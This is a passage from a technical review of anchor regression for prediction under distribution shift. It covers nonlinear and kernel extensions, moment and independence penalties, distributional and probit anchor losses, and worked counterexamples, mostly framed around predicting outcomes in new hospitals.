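For nonlinear f this step does not go through. The argument that m is linear holds only at the observed dummy values, and a function with the right values at 0 and 1 may do anything at 3. Take the same system as in the counterexample, X = A + ε_X and Y = X² + ε_Y, but let A be 0 or 1. The rule

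f(x) = 0.9x² + 0.1x + 0.1

has mean residual 0.1(a² − a), which is zero in both training categories. At A = 3 it is 0.6, and the error beyond outcome noise rises from 0.03 in each category to 0.63. If the system and the rule were both linear, m would be a straight line, so being zero at 0 and 1 would make it zero everywhere. The corollary is therefore sound for reweighting known categories, but amplified values require the extra assumption that m stays linear beyond them.

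Bühlmann also tested amplified dummies in a simulation with two groups of 150 observations, tripling the dummy values at test time. The results were consistent with those for continuous anchors, where an anchor penalty with γ = 7 reduced prediction errors in most settings. But the true function was a sum of two inputs and two step functions. It is linear plus a constant far from the training data, so the simulation is a mild test of extrapolation.

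### When some function meets the constraint

The result at γ = ∞ is useful only if some f satisfies the constraint. Bühlmann points out that such an f is certain to exist when the anchor A is an instrument and the outcome is the true function f₀ of the inputs plus a term that depends only on hidden variables and noise. The residual from f₀ is then independent of A.

If the anchor also affects the outcome directly, the answer depends on how flexible f is. A linear rule has only one coefficient per input to satisfy one equation per anchor, so it usually fails when there are more anchors than inputs. A flexible f isn't limited by the number of inputs. With discrete environments, it must give each hospital the right average prediction, which is possible as long as no hospital's input distribution is a linear combination of the others'. If two hospitals have identical input distributions but different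 average outcomes, no function of the inputs will work.

This flexibility can also make the constraint useless. Suppose the inputs reveal which hospital a patient is in, perhaps through which laboratory tests are missing. The residual of the ordinary regression function E[Y | X] averages zero at every value of the inputs, so it also averages zero within every hospital. Ordinary regression therefore already satisfies the constraint, and minimizing the anchor loss with any γ ≥ 1 gives the same function. A flexible model can fit the differences between the training hospitals without learning anything that applies to a new one.

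### Requiring more moments to vanish

The linear projection does not capture curved dependence of the residual on continuous anchors. For cases where the mean residual is highly nonlinear in A, Bühlmann suggested penalizing the largest value of E[g(A)(Y − f(X))] over a class of functions g. In the quadratic counterexample, g(a) = a² − 1 would be enough to detect the dependence.

Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Moment Restriction for Instrumental Variable Regression*, showed how to do this without choosing the functions by hand. They take the largest squared moment over all g of norm at most one in the function space that a kernel k defines. The maximum has a closed form:

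E[R R′ k(A, A′)]

Here (R′, A′) is an independent copy of (R, A). The sample version averages the product of residuals over all pairs of observations, weighting each product by the similarity k of the pair's anchors. It is large when observations with similar anchors tend to have residuals of the same sign. When the anchors have mean zero, the ordinary anchor penalty is the special case k(a, a′) = aᵀE[AAᵀ]⁻¹a′.

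For kernels that satisfy a strict positivity condition, such as the Gaussian kernel, the penalty is zero exactly when the mean residual is zero at almost every anchor value. In the quadratic counterexample, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives a penalty of about 0.002, whereas the linear projection gives exactly zero. The penalty is convex in f and works with neural networks as well as kernel methods.

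When the anchor is a hospital label, however, the additional moments impose no new restriction, because every function of a discrete anchor is already a linear combination of an intercept and dummy variables. They help only with anchors such as time or age.

Zhang and colleagues, who were estimating causal effects, proved that their estimator converges to the causal function and is asymptotically normal. The proof requires the anchor to be a valid instrument. It also requires completeness, meaning that no two different functions in the class have the same conditional mean given A. An anchor with m categories gives only m equations, so completeness fails for a function with more than m free coefficients. Robustness does not require identifying the causal function, but without identification the guarantee is again only that the mean residual is constant across the observed anchor values.

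Nor does a richer projection restore the finite-γ guarantee. In the example with the nonlinear confounder, adding A² − 1 as a second anchor gives the fit

f(x) = (1 − d)x² + 2d, with d = 1/(3 + γ)

which now approaches the causal function as γ grows. At γ = 7 the error at A = 3 is 2.62, down from about 7.4 without the extra anchor. The anchor loss is 1.80, but the error at squared shift 7 is 2.26 (both without outcome noise), so the loss still understates the worst case.

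### Requiring independent residuals

Even if every mean residual is zero, the spread of the residuals may depend on the anchor. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, give an example in which the moments contain no information at all:

X = AH + ε_X, Y = X + H + ε_Y

The variables A, H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent and standard normal. The anchor A changes how strongly the hidden confounder H affects X but leaves the mean of X at zero. A linear rule with coefficient 1 + d has a mean residual of zero at every anchor value for every d, so no moment penalty can distinguish between coefficients. The residual variance at A = a is (1 − da)² + d² + 1, which is constant in a only for d = 0. Requiring the residual to be independent of A therefore identifies the true coefficient.

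The difference matters for prediction if A is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability. Least squares and anchor regression at every γ then give the coefficient 4/3. That coefficient has risk 2.11 where A = 0 and 1.56 where A = 1, while the true coefficient has risk 2 in both groups. The prediction rule is linear, so the failure comes entirely from the product AH in the system.

Saengkyongam and colleagues measure dependence between residuals and anchors with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC compares how similar the residuals of each pair of observations are with how similar their anchors are. With suitable kernels, its population value is zero exactly when residual and anchor are independent. Their method HSIC-X minimises HSIC, and HSIC-X-pen adds λ times the prediction loss to the objective. They choose the largest λ for which a statistical test does not reject independence.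 The objective is not convex, so they start the optimisation from the least-squares fit and restart from random values if the test rejects the solution.

They prove three results for instruments:

- **Consistency.** HSIC-X converges to the causal function if the function is a combination of known, bounded basis functions and independence identifies it. The proof also requires a compact parameter set and fixed, smooth kernels, and it assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum.
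- **Constant risk.** If f makes the residual independent of A, its expected loss is the same under every new distribution of A that stays within the observed range. This holds for any convex loss and does not require identifying the causal function.
- **Worst-case optimality.** Among all functions, the independent-residual function with the lowest training loss has the smallest worst-case risk, provided the shifts are strong enough. One of them must remove the confounding between the hidden variables and the inputs that the anchor affects, given the other inputs, while leaving the range of the inputs unchanged.

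The second result holds because the residual has the same distribution at every observed anchor value, so changing how often each value occurs cannot change the residual's overall distribution. Unlike Bühlmann's proposition, the result covers the risk and all higher moments.

The third result also shows why the best rule need not be causal. Suppose X₁ = H, X₂ = A + H and Y = f₀(X₁, X₂) + H + ε_Y. The causal function f₀ leaves the residual H + ε_Y. Predicting with f₀(x₁, x₂) + x₁ leaves only ε_Y, which is also independent of the anchor and has lower variance.

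The restriction to observed anchor values is necessary. In the dummy-variable example above, the rule 0.9x² + 0.1x + 0.1 has the same residual distribution at A = 0 and A = 1 because the two cases are mirror images. The rule therefore satisfies the independence requirement, but it still fails at A = 3. No penalty that uses only the residual distributions in the observed categories could rule it out. Larger shifts also require predicting for inputs outside the training range, which is a separate problem.

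In simulations, independence helped where the theory suggests it should. With 1,000 observations, a binary instrument and a function with 12 coefficients, two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares at every instrument strength tested, and HSIC-X did much better than both. In a separate test of prediction under shifts, HSIC-X-pen was more robust than least squares and anchor regression, and less conservative than the true causal function when shifts were small. But that simulation favours HSIC-X-pen, because the anchor mainly changed an input's variance and barely changed its mean.

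For hospitals, the main weakness is that it may be impossible to make the residuals independent of the hospital. If outcomes are noisier in one hospital than in another, even the true function's residuals depend on the hospital. Londschien proved that linear anchor regression keeps its guarantee in this case, but the independence results do not apply if no function achieves independence. Forcing the residual distributions to match could then make f less accurate in the less noisy hospital. HSIC-X-pen with a fixed positive λ allows a compromise between independence and accuracy, but no theorem relates λ to a size of shift.

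### A worst-case result for reweighted inputs

Yang and colleagues have a worst-case result for nonlinear functions at finite penalty strength, but their method uses no anchors, and the result covers shifts that reweight observations according to their predicted values. For each threshold, the method compares the average squared error among observations with predictions below that threshold to the overall average, and it penalizes the squared difference. The resulting objective corresponds to a regularized worst case over these shifts.

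In the quadratic counterexample, this penalty is zero for the true function and positive for 0.9x² + 0.2, whose error varies with the prediction. But reweighting by a function of the inputs leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged. In the example with the nonlinear confounder, increasing the anchor changes that distribution, because a large X then more often comes from a large A than from a large H. The result does not cover such shifts, which are the main reason for using anchors.

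## Choosing a loss for classes, counts, censored times and whole distributions

The anchor loss needs a residual Y − f(X), and many outcomes do not provide a useful one. If a patient leaves a study alive after 30 days, the survival time is censored, meaning it is known only to exceed 30 days. For severity grades from 1 to 4, differences have no fixed meaning, because the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

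For a yes-or-no outcome the residual is defined, but squared error penalizes confident mistakes only lightly. If an event occurs, the squared error is 1.00 for a predicted probability of 0.001 and 0.81 for 0.1, whereas the negative log-likelihood is 6.9 and 2.3 respectively. Squared error also depends only on the mean of a forecast distribution, so it does not measure whether the distribution has the right width.

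### Transformation models

Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace squared error with the negative log-likelihood and ordinary residuals with score residuals. They use transformation models, which describe the whole distribution of the outcome given the inputs x:

P(Y ≤ y | x) = F(h(y | x)), with h(y | x) = h₀(y) − xᵀβ

Here F is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal or the logistic, and h₀ is an increasing function that the method estimates. For a continuous outcome, h₀ is a flexible polynomial, and for an ordered outcome, it is a list of increasing thresholds. The inputs only shift the curve h up or down, but the mean of Y can still be a nonlinear function of x.

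If F is normal and h₀ is a straight line, the model is ordinary linear regression with normal errors. A logistic F with thresholds gives ordered logistic regression, and F(z) = 1 − exp(−eᶻ) gives the Cox proportional hazards model, the standard model for survival times. Counts can be modeled the same way, with one threshold per count, but Kook and colleagues left them to future work.

### The score residual

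To define a residual for all these cases, subtract a number α from h, differentiate the log-likelihood of one observation with respect to α, and set α = 0. The result measures how strongly that observation would pull on an extra intercept. With f for the density of F, and h(y) short for h(y | x), the chain rule gives:

| What is known about Y | Likelihood | Score residual |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value y | f(h(y)) h₀′(y) | −f′(h(y)) / f(h(y)) |
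| Y > c | 1 − F(h(c)) | f(h(c)) / (1 − F(h(c))) |
| Y ≤ c | F(h(c)) | −f(h(c)) / F(h(c)) |
| a < Y ≤ b | F(h(b)) − F(h(a)) | (f(h(a)) − f(h(b))) / (F(h(b)) − F(h(a))) |

In the normal linear model −φ′(z)/φ(z) = z, so the score residual is the ordinary residual divided by the standard deviation σ.

In the Cox model for censored survival times, h(y | x) = log Λ(y | x), where the cumulative hazard Λ is the risk of death that a patient has accumulated by time y. A patient still alive at time c contributes the log-likelihood −Λ(c | x)e^(−α), whose derivative at α = 0, the residual, is Λ(c | x). A patient who dies at time y contributes an additional −α, so the residual is Λ(y | x) − 1. If Λ = 0.3 on day 30, a patient censored that day has residual 0.3 and one who dies that day has −0.7. This is the martingale residual from survival analysis with the opposite sign. When hospitals are the anchors,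 P_A r is the expected minus the actual number of deaths in a hospital, divided by its number of patients, so the penalty grows as the model's expected death counts for hospitals move further from the actual counts.

For a binary outcome, code y as 1 or −1 and let f(x) now be the model's score. The probit model sets P(Y = y | x) = Φ(y f(x)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. Differentiating log Φ(yf) with respect to an intercept added to f gives

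r = y φ(f) / Φ(yf)

An event at score 0 has a residual of 0.399/0.5 = 0.80. A non-event at score 2, where the predicted probability of an event is 98%, has a residual of −0.0540/0.0228 = −2.37. An event at the same score has a residual of 0.06.

In a logistic model, the score residual is the 0–1 outcome minus its predicted probability p, so it never exceeds 1 in size. The logistic penalty is therefore zero for a hospital whose expected number of events equals the actual number. The probit residual multiplies the same difference by φ(f)/(p(1 − p)), which rises from 1.6 at score f = 0 to 2.4 at f = 2, so the probit penalty gives more weight to patients with extreme predictions.

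### The loss, and what it becomes in the normal case

The distributional anchor loss is

E[−log-likelihood] + ξ E[(P_A r)²]

with ξ ≥ 0. For the normal linear model with residual R = Y − Xᵀb it equals, up to a constant,

log σ + (E[R²] + 2ξ E[(P_A R)²]) / (2σ²)

The bracket is the linear anchor loss with γ = 1 + 2ξ, so the coefficients are the same as in linear anchor regression for any γ ≥ 1.

The linear guarantee also applies here. For a normal forecast with fixed σ, the expected negative log-likelihood is a constant plus the mean squared error divided by 2σ². Its largest value over the linear shift set is therefore exactly the loss above, whether or not the data are normal. Minimising over σ sets σ² equal to the anchor loss, the worst-case mean squared error, so the forecast is wide enough for the worst shift in the set.

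In the worked example from the linear theory, with one input, one anchor and γ = 7, this gives σ² = 1.89, compared with 1.67 for least squares. The anchor forecast's expected negative log-likelihood is 1.72 in training and 1.74 at squared shift 7, compared with 1.67 and 1.87 for least squares. If the shifts are normal with mean square 7, a 95% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time with the least-squares forecast and 95% of the time with the anchor forecast.

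### What is proved beyond the normal case

For other transformation models, Kook and colleagues prove a counterpart of Bühlmann's result on constant mean residuals, using score residuals instead of ordinary ones. Their result keeps the original conditions, including a mean residual that is linear in A. It also assumes that the inputs and hidden confounders depend linearly on the anchors, that the anchors and all noise terms are independent of one another, and that the outcome follows a transformation model given the inputs, hidden confounders and anchors. Like the original, it covers only the mean of the residuals and does not apply to any finite penalty strength.

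Valid instruments do not guarantee that a fitted coefficient is causal, even without confounding. Suppose an event occurs when βX + H + Z > 0, where H and Z are standard normal, independent of each other and of X, and the anchor A is a valid instrument for X. Since H + Z has variance 2, the probability of the event given x is Φ(βx/√2). A probit fit on x therefore has coefficient β/√2, which is 29% smaller than β, the effect of X at a fixed value of H. The mean score residual of this fit is zero at every x, and hence at every value of the anchor, so the coefficient is the same at every penalty strength. For forecasting, β/√2 is the right coefficient, because H is not observed at prediction time.

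No theorem bounds the worst-case log-likelihood, and a simple example shows that the loss cannot bound it in general. Let X = A, let A be 2 or −2 with equal probability, and let the event have probability Φ(X). The true model has mean score residual zero everywhere, so its loss is 0.11 for every ξ. If the anchor is 0 at test time, the event has probability 1/2 and the expected loss rises to 0.69. In the linear theory a smaller shift never hurts, but here removing the shift makes the outcome harder to predict. No forecast could avoid that rise, so the true model is still the best choice, but its training loss is a poor guide to its worst-case loss.

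### Early evidence

Kook and colleagues tested the method in four simulated systems, each repeated at least 100 times. In a linear system with 300 training observations, they increased the variance of the anchors tenfold at test time. With ξ = 6, the negative log-likelihood fell at every quantile, and it fell most for the observations hardest to predict. The gain was similar in a system with a nonlinear effect when the mean of each anchor moved from 0 to about 10. But a linear anchor model did almost as well there, because the true function is linear outside the training range.

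In the other two systems, the anchor was a valid instrument. One had a skewed continuous outcome and an anchor that was ±1 in training and 3.6 at test time. A stronger penalty improved the forecasts but biased the estimate of the coefficient, whose true value was 0.3. A misspecified linear anchor model had lower loss than the correct model on most of the harder half of the observations, so getting the distribution's shape right did not ensure more robustness.

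The last system had an ordered outcome with 4, 6 or 10 classes. The penalty helped when the test shift was large relative to the variation in training, for example when the anchor had a weak effect and moved from ±1 to 3. It made forecasts worse when the anchor had a strong effect and stayed at 1. Very large shifts are also a problem for ordered outcomes because they push nearly all observations into the first or last class.

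The real-data application predicts median house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with 92 towns as anchors. The data record prices above $50,000 as exactly $50,000, so these are censored. Kook and colleagues fitted each model to 91 towns and tested it on the remaining one. Three areas, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End, were consistently the hardest to predict. Penalties of ξ = 1 and ξ = 10 improved the forecasts there with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, but stronger penalties made the average forecast gradually worse. Treating the high prices as censored also improved the forecasts in these three areas, and the penalty then improved them by slightly less.

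The penalised forecasts for Beacon Hill were also wider, and a comparison with an unpenalised model that has a larger variance would help show how much of the gain comes from width alone. The environments are also small, with an average of 5.5 tracts per town. If all towns had that size, noise in their mean residuals would make ξ = 10, which is nominally γ = 21, act like a γ of about 4.5 in the normal model.

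All coefficients shrank towards zero as the penalty grew. Kook and colleagues take this as a sign that the town may be a weak instrument, meaning that it has little effect on the inputs. The shrinkage may also come from the loss itself. No fit with a handful of coefficients can bring the mean residuals of 92 towns to zero, so in the normal model σ² grows without limit as ξ does. Transformation models express coefficients in units of σ, so the coefficients shrink to zero even if the predicted price differences do not.

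### Why probit and not logistic

For yes-or-no outcomes such as circulatory failure, Londschien and colleagues use the same kind of loss with a probit model:

−Σᵢ log Φ(yᵢfᵢ) + ½(γ − 1) ‖P_A r‖²

They prefer it to the more common logistic model because they need a convex loss. Their boosted trees update predictions using the loss's second derivative, and these updates can go in the wrong direction where the loss curves downwards.

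The difference is easy to see for a patient who is alone in an environment. Let q be the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. The second derivative of the logistic anchor loss with respect to the score is

q(1 − q) [1 + (γ − 1)(2q − 3q²)]

As q approaches 1, the term in square brackets tends to 2 − γ, so for γ above 2 the loss is concave at confident mistakes. At γ = 4 this happens once q exceeds 0.80. The logistic residual cannot exceed 1, so the penalty levels off where the prediction is worst. The probit residual keeps growing as the prediction gets worse, and for a single patient the probit loss is convex for every γ ≥ 1.

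Londschien and colleagues state that the probit objective is convex in general, but it is not convex when both outcomes occur in one environment. For example, suppose a hospital has two patients, one with score 1 who had an event and one with score 2 who did not. Their residuals are 0.29 and −2.37. With γ = 4, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the first patient's score is −0.35. The predictions are too high for this hospital overall, so lowering the first patient's score reduces the penalty. This makes a correct prediction worse, but the first residual grows and cancels more of the second.

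The problem shrinks as the fit improves, because the term that can make the curvature negative is proportional to the hospital's mean score residual. When the mean residuals are near zero, the loss curves upwards under either model. The probit's advantage is therefore greatest where predictions are confidently wrong and mostly in one direction.

### Penalising differences in forecast quality

The anchor penalty compares average residuals between environments. *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the quality of forecasts, measured with a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is smallest when the forecast is the true distribution. The method minimises the average score plus λ times a measure of the score's spread across environments, such as the variance.

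In their main model the outcome is

Y = μ(X) + s(X) ε_Y

where the noise ε_Y may be correlated with X through hidden confounders. Environments may change the inputs in any way, but they do not act on the outcome directly or change ε_Y. The target is the distribution that Y would have if someone set X to x, which differs from the ordinary conditional distribution when there is confounding.

If s is constant, predicting μ(X) has the same squared error under every intervention on the inputs and is worst-case optimal. Henzi and colleagues prove that constant risk can be impossible when forecasting whole distributions. Suppose the noise is normal, one input determines the mean, which can take any value, and another determines s, which can take any positive value. Then no strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the true distribution minimises) gives the target forecast the same risk under all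 interventions.

To see why, suppose a correct forecast always had risk c. The forecast "normal with mean 0 and variance 2" is wrong for data from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, so its expected score is worse than c for every m. If m is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The forecast is then correct and should have risk c, but its score averaged over m is still worse than c, which is a contradiction.

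The risk can stay constant over a smaller set of shifts. Under the negative log-likelihood, the risk of the target forecast is a constant plus E[log s(X)]. If s(x) = exp(cᵀx), for a coefficient vector c, the risk stays constant as long as the mean of X does not move along c, even if the variances and correlations of the inputs change. The continuous ranked probability score, a common alternative, scales with s(X), so its risk also depends on how the inputs and the hidden noise vary together.

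One of their examples has independent standard normal inputs and

Y = X₁ + exp(X₂) ε_Y

where ε_Y has variance 3 and covariance 1 with each input. The intervention adds t times each input to the other. The target forecast has risk 1.97 for every t, while the ordinary conditional distribution from training has risk 1.42 + t². The target forecast is therefore much worse if nothing changes, and better once t exceeds 0.74.

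The method is proven consistent for parametric models with identifiable parameters. In the normal model with a linear mean and exponential scale, the parameters are identifiable if there is no confounding, and otherwise under further conditions on the environments. The method then guarantees constant risk over the restricted shifts. It has no counterpart to γ, because λ does not correspond to a size of shift.

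Equal risk across hospitals is also a doubtful aim, for the same reason that independent residuals are. If some hospitals' patients are inherently harder to predict, the penalty can favour forecasts that do worse in hospitals where prediction is easier.

### Using inputs from the target hospital

Both approaches so far produce one forecast rule for all new environments. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, adapt the forecast to a particular target, using its inputs but not its outcomes. They assume a linear model Y = βᵀX + ε in which ε is correlated with X through hidden confounders, and the vector of covariances K is the same everywhere. For normal data, the mean outcome in environment e is then

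βᵀX + KᵀΣₑ⁻¹(X − μₑ)

where μₑ and Σₑ are the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs there. The first term is the causal effect, and the second is what the inputs reveal about the hidden confounders. Training data identify β and K if the environments' input means point in enough different directions, which takes at least p + 1 environments for p inputs and an intercept. The target's inputs supply μ₀ and Σ₀.

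In the worked example from the linear theory, with each anchor value as an environment and the target's mean input known, this gives a squared error of 1.5 at every shift, compared with 1.89 for anchor regression with γ = 7 at the edge of its shift set. The gain depends on the new hospital shifting in the same way as the old ones. In the variant where the anchor also raised the outcome directly, the error is still 1.5 if the input and outcome shift together as in training. If only the input shifts, with squared size 7, the error is 8.5, worse than anchor regression's 7.33.

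García Meixide and Ríos Insua put prior distributions on all parameters and average the forecast over the posterior, so the forecast intervals also reflect uncertainty about β and K. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true β and K as the sample from every environment grows, if the model is correct, its parameters are identifiable, the prior puts weight near the true values, and the log-likelihood ratios have finite variance. A second theorem states an exponential rate, but as written it gives no usable bound. Its exponent contains the smallest gap in fit between the true parameters and any others, and that gap can be arbitrarily close to zero when the parameters are continuous.

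Neither theorem guarantees that a 95% interval contains 95% of outcomes in a new environment, and the paper leaves this question open. In simulations from the assumed model, with 24 runs per setting, the intervals contained between 90% and 96% of outcomes, compared with 80% to 91% for least squares. In a study of body mass index, a model trained on Spain's mainland coastal provinces gave intervals that contained 95% of outcomes in Madrid. This result supports the method in one new region, under the assumptions that province affects body mass index only through the measured lifestyle factors and that confounding is the same in every province.

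## Fitting anchor regression with kernels

A kernel method is linear regression on a large, fixed set of nonlinear functions of the inputs, called features. Because the predictor is linear in the features, one can transform the data once and run an ordinary regression, as in linear anchor regression. The guarantee carries over only if the features also shift as the linear theorem assumes, which they usually do not.

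### Linear regression on features

The predictor is f(x) = hᵀψ(x), where ψ(x) is the vector of features and h is the vector of coefficients. With the features x and x², this is quadratic regression. Kernel ridge regression chooses h to minimise the average squared error plus ξ‖h‖². The ridge penalty ξ keeps the coefficients small, which is essential when there are more features than observations.

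The solution depends on the features only through the inner products k(x, x′) = ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′). We can evaluate the kernel k without listing the features. For example, k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)² corresponds to the features 1, √2·x and x². The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²) corresponds to infinitely many features. With this kernel, the fitted function is a weighted sum of bumps of width s centred on the training inputs.

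### Kernel anchor regression step by step

Shi and Xu (2022), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery via Kernel Anchor Regression*, use one kernel for the inputs and another, with features φ(A), for the anchors. With R = Y − hᵀψ(X), their objective is

E[(R − P_φ R)²] + γ E[(P_φ R)²]

where P_φ R is the best linear prediction of the residual from φ(A). This is Bühlmann's nonlinear objective for functions of the form hᵀψ(x), with a projection that can also capture curved dependence on the anchors. The fit has three steps:

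1. Regress the features ψ(X) on φ(A) with ridge penalty α₁, and the outcome Y on φ(A) with ridge penalty α₂. Call the fitted values ψ̂(A) and Ŷ(A).
2. Form the transformed features ψ_γ = ψ(X) + (√γ − 1)ψ̂(A) and the transformed outcome Y_γ = Y + (√γ − 1)Ŷ(A).
3. Run kernel ridge regression of Y_γ on ψ_γ with penalty ξ. The prediction for a new input x is hᵀψ(x).

Shi and Xu prove that with exact projections and no ridge penalty, step 3 minimises the objective. As in the linear case, the transformation multiplies the part of the residual that the anchors explain by √γ and leaves the rest unchanged.

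Step 1 has to project the features, not the inputs. Suppose X = A + ε_X, where A and ε_X are independent standard normals, and Y = X³. The average of X³ given A is A³ + 3A, but cubing the average of X given A gives A³. Regressing Y on A³ therefore gives a coefficient of 1.6 instead of the true value of 1. Econometricians call this mistake the forbidden regression. In the nonlinear simulations of *Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2026), it caused large biases even when the estimator used the true average of X given the instrument.

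Infinitely many features are no obstacle, because ψ̂(A) is a weighted sum of the training features. If the same n observations serve every step and α₁ = α₂ = α, let K and K_A be the matrices of kernel values between all pairs of inputs and all pairs of anchors, and set

S = K_A(K_A + nαI)⁻¹ and W = I + (√γ − 1)S

The prediction is then

f(x) = k(x)ᵀWᵀ(WKWᵀ + nξI)⁻¹WY

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and Y is the vector of training outcomes.

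Shi and Xu split the data instead. Their three-stage version uses separate samples for the two projections and the final regression. Their two-stage version estimates both projections on one sample with a shared α. This applies the same weights to features and outcome, so the transformed residual depends only on the original residuals. With separate samples, errors in the two projections do not cancel, even for a function that fits the outcome perfectly.

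### Tuning parameters

The analyst must choose γ, the ridge penalties α₁, α₂ and ξ, and a bandwidth s for each Gaussian kernel. In their main experiment, Shi and Xu set each ridge penalty to 1.5/√n, where n is the number of observations in that stage, and each bandwidth to the median distance between observations.

The projection penalties also change the effective γ. For example, a dataset might have 250 observations from ten equally large hospitals, with an anchor kernel that is 1 within a hospital and 0 between hospitals. With α = 1.5/√250, the ridge regression shrinks each hospital's average by the factor 25/(25 + 23.7) = 0.51. The transformation then multiplies a hospital's mean residual by 1 + 0.51(√γ − 1) instead of √γ, so the effective γ is about 3.4 when the nominal γ is 7.

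### What Shi and Xu prove

Their first theorem assumes bounded kernels, a bounded outcome, a best predictor that the kernel can represent, and smoothness of that predictor and of the projections. Under these assumptions, the three-stage estimator's excess anchor loss on the training distribution shrinks at the rate m^(−bc/(bc+1)), where m is the size of the final regression sample. Here b > 1 measures how quickly the variance of the transformed features falls from one principal direction to the next, and c, between 1 and 2, measures the smoothness of the best predictor. For b = c = 2, the rate is m^(−0.8).

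This rate requires very large projection samples. Even in the smoothest case the theorem allows, each sample must grow faster than m³, whereas the main experiment uses 250 observations per projection and 200 for the final regression. The two-stage version has a weaker guarantee because one shared α may not suit both projections.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which h equals the causal effect of the features on the outcome. The bias is the sum C⊥ + γC∥ multiplied by an inverse matrix. C⊥ is the covariance between features and outcome created by hidden confounding, and C∥ is the covariance created when the anchor affects the outcome by routes other than the inputs. The bias is zero at γ = 0 if there is no confounding, and at γ = ∞ if the instrument is valid and the anchors move every feature. It is also zero if C∥ = −aC⊥ for some a > 0 and γ = 1/a. Adding −0.5A to the outcome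 in the linear worked example gives a = 0.5, so γ = 2 recovers β exactly. But an analyst cannot observe a, and with many features the two terms would have to cancel for every feature at the same γ.

Neither theorem bounds the worst-case risk under shifts. In the published version, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Effects via Kernel Anchor Regression* (2023), Shi and Xu leave that question to future work and concede that nonlinear anchor regression "may not perform well in terms of generalization".

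### Early experiments

The main simulation has inputs between 0 and 1 and the outcome

Y = 0.75H − 0.25A + ln(|16X − 8| + 1) · sign(X − 0.5)

Shi and Xu drew 700 observations in each of 50 trials, set γ = 2, and measured each estimate's squared distance from the true causal function. Both versions of kernel anchor regression had lower error than kernel instrumental variables (the case γ = ∞), kernel regression with the anchors regressed out (γ = 0), and the linear methods. The three-stage version had slightly lower error than the two-stage version.

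The advantage over γ = ∞ must come from finite-sample effects, such as lower variance, rather than from lower bias. The hidden confounder's correlation with the anchor outweighs the anchor's negative direct effect, so C⊥ and C∥ have the same sign. In a linear approximation, the slope error per standard deviation of the normal variable underlying X is 0.18 at γ = 2 and 0.11 at γ = ∞.

A second simulation, with a valid instrument and 1,000 observations, supports the same conclusion. Kernel instrumental variables did better than most settings of kernel anchor regression but worse than γ = 2. However, according to the supplement to the 2023 paper, Shi and Xu tuned the projection penalties separately for each method to minimise the error against the true function, which is unknown in practice. For γ = 5, 10 and 100, the best penalty was the largest they tried, so a wider search might have lowered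 the error for those values. In another test the true function was linear, yet kernel anchor regression still beat the linear methods. Shrinkage from the ridge penalties is a more likely reason than flexibility, which cannot explain that result.

In two tests involving a change of population, Shi and Xu trained on observations with a negative anchor and tested on the rest, then swapped the halves. Three-stage kernel anchor regression had the lowest prediction error, and its error changed least when the halves were swapped. This is encouraging, but the inputs of the two halves overlap heavily, so the tests required little extrapolation.

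The other test used 1,000 people from a US survey of medical spending, with the amount smoked as input, medical expenditure as outcome and the age at which a person last smoked as anchor. When trained on men, kernel anchor regression with γ = 2.9 predicted women's expenditure better than the other kernel methods or linear anchor regression did. The penalty does not target this kind of shift, because sex was not the anchor. The anchor is also doubtful, since illness often makes people quit. Accurate prediction for women does not establish a better estimate of smoking's causal effect, although Shi and Xu take the lower error as a sign of one.

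### Later work on the instrumental-variables limit

Later kernel theory has concentrated on γ = ∞. Meunier, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Regression via Kernel Methods is Minimax Optimal*, point out that earlier analyses of kernel instrumental variables, on which Shi and Xu's proofs build, assume that the data identify the causal function. They prove convergence without this assumption, at a rate that no method can improve on over the class of functions they consider. They too leave open whether projection samples of the same order as the regression sample would be enough.

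Hospital labels rarely identify a nonlinear function, which means that many functions can fit the instrumental-variables equation. In that case, the estimator of Meunier and colleagues converges to the solution with the smallest norm ‖h‖. As γ grows, the minimiser of the unpenalised anchor loss instead approaches the solution with the smallest squared error, which is the better choice for prediction. *Uniform inference for kernel instrumental variable regression* (2025) adds confidence bands for the whole function, and *Nonparametric Instrumental Kernel Regression* (2026) extends the theory to vector-valued outcomes and misspecified models. These results are about estimating the instrumental-variables solution, so they do not provide the missing worst-case bound for finite γ.

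### The shift must be additive in the features

The linear theorem carries over if the features, and not the inputs, follow a linear structural equation model:

(ψ(X), Y, H) = B(ψ(X), Y, H) + ε + v

The residual Y − hᵀψ(X) is then wᵀ(ε + v), and the linear proof applies without change. Sola and colleagues learn features from data so that shifts become additive, then apply this argument to those features. As in the linear case, the shift must leave the noise distribution unchanged.

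An additive shift in the inputs usually violates this condition. Let X = A + ε_X with standard normal noise, and use the features X and X². Moving A from 0 to 2 adds 2 to X, but it adds 4 + 4ε_X to X². The effect on the features is:

| | A = 0 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of X | 0 | 2 |
| Variance of X | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of X² | 1 | 5 |
| Variance of X² | 2 | 18 |
| Covariance of X and X² | 0 | 4 |

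No shift that the theorem allows produces the right-hand column. A fixed additive shift would leave the variance of X² at 2. A random shift uncorrelated with the noise could raise it to 18. But the variance of X has not changed, so the part of the shift acting on X must be constant, and the covariance of X and X² would then stay at zero.

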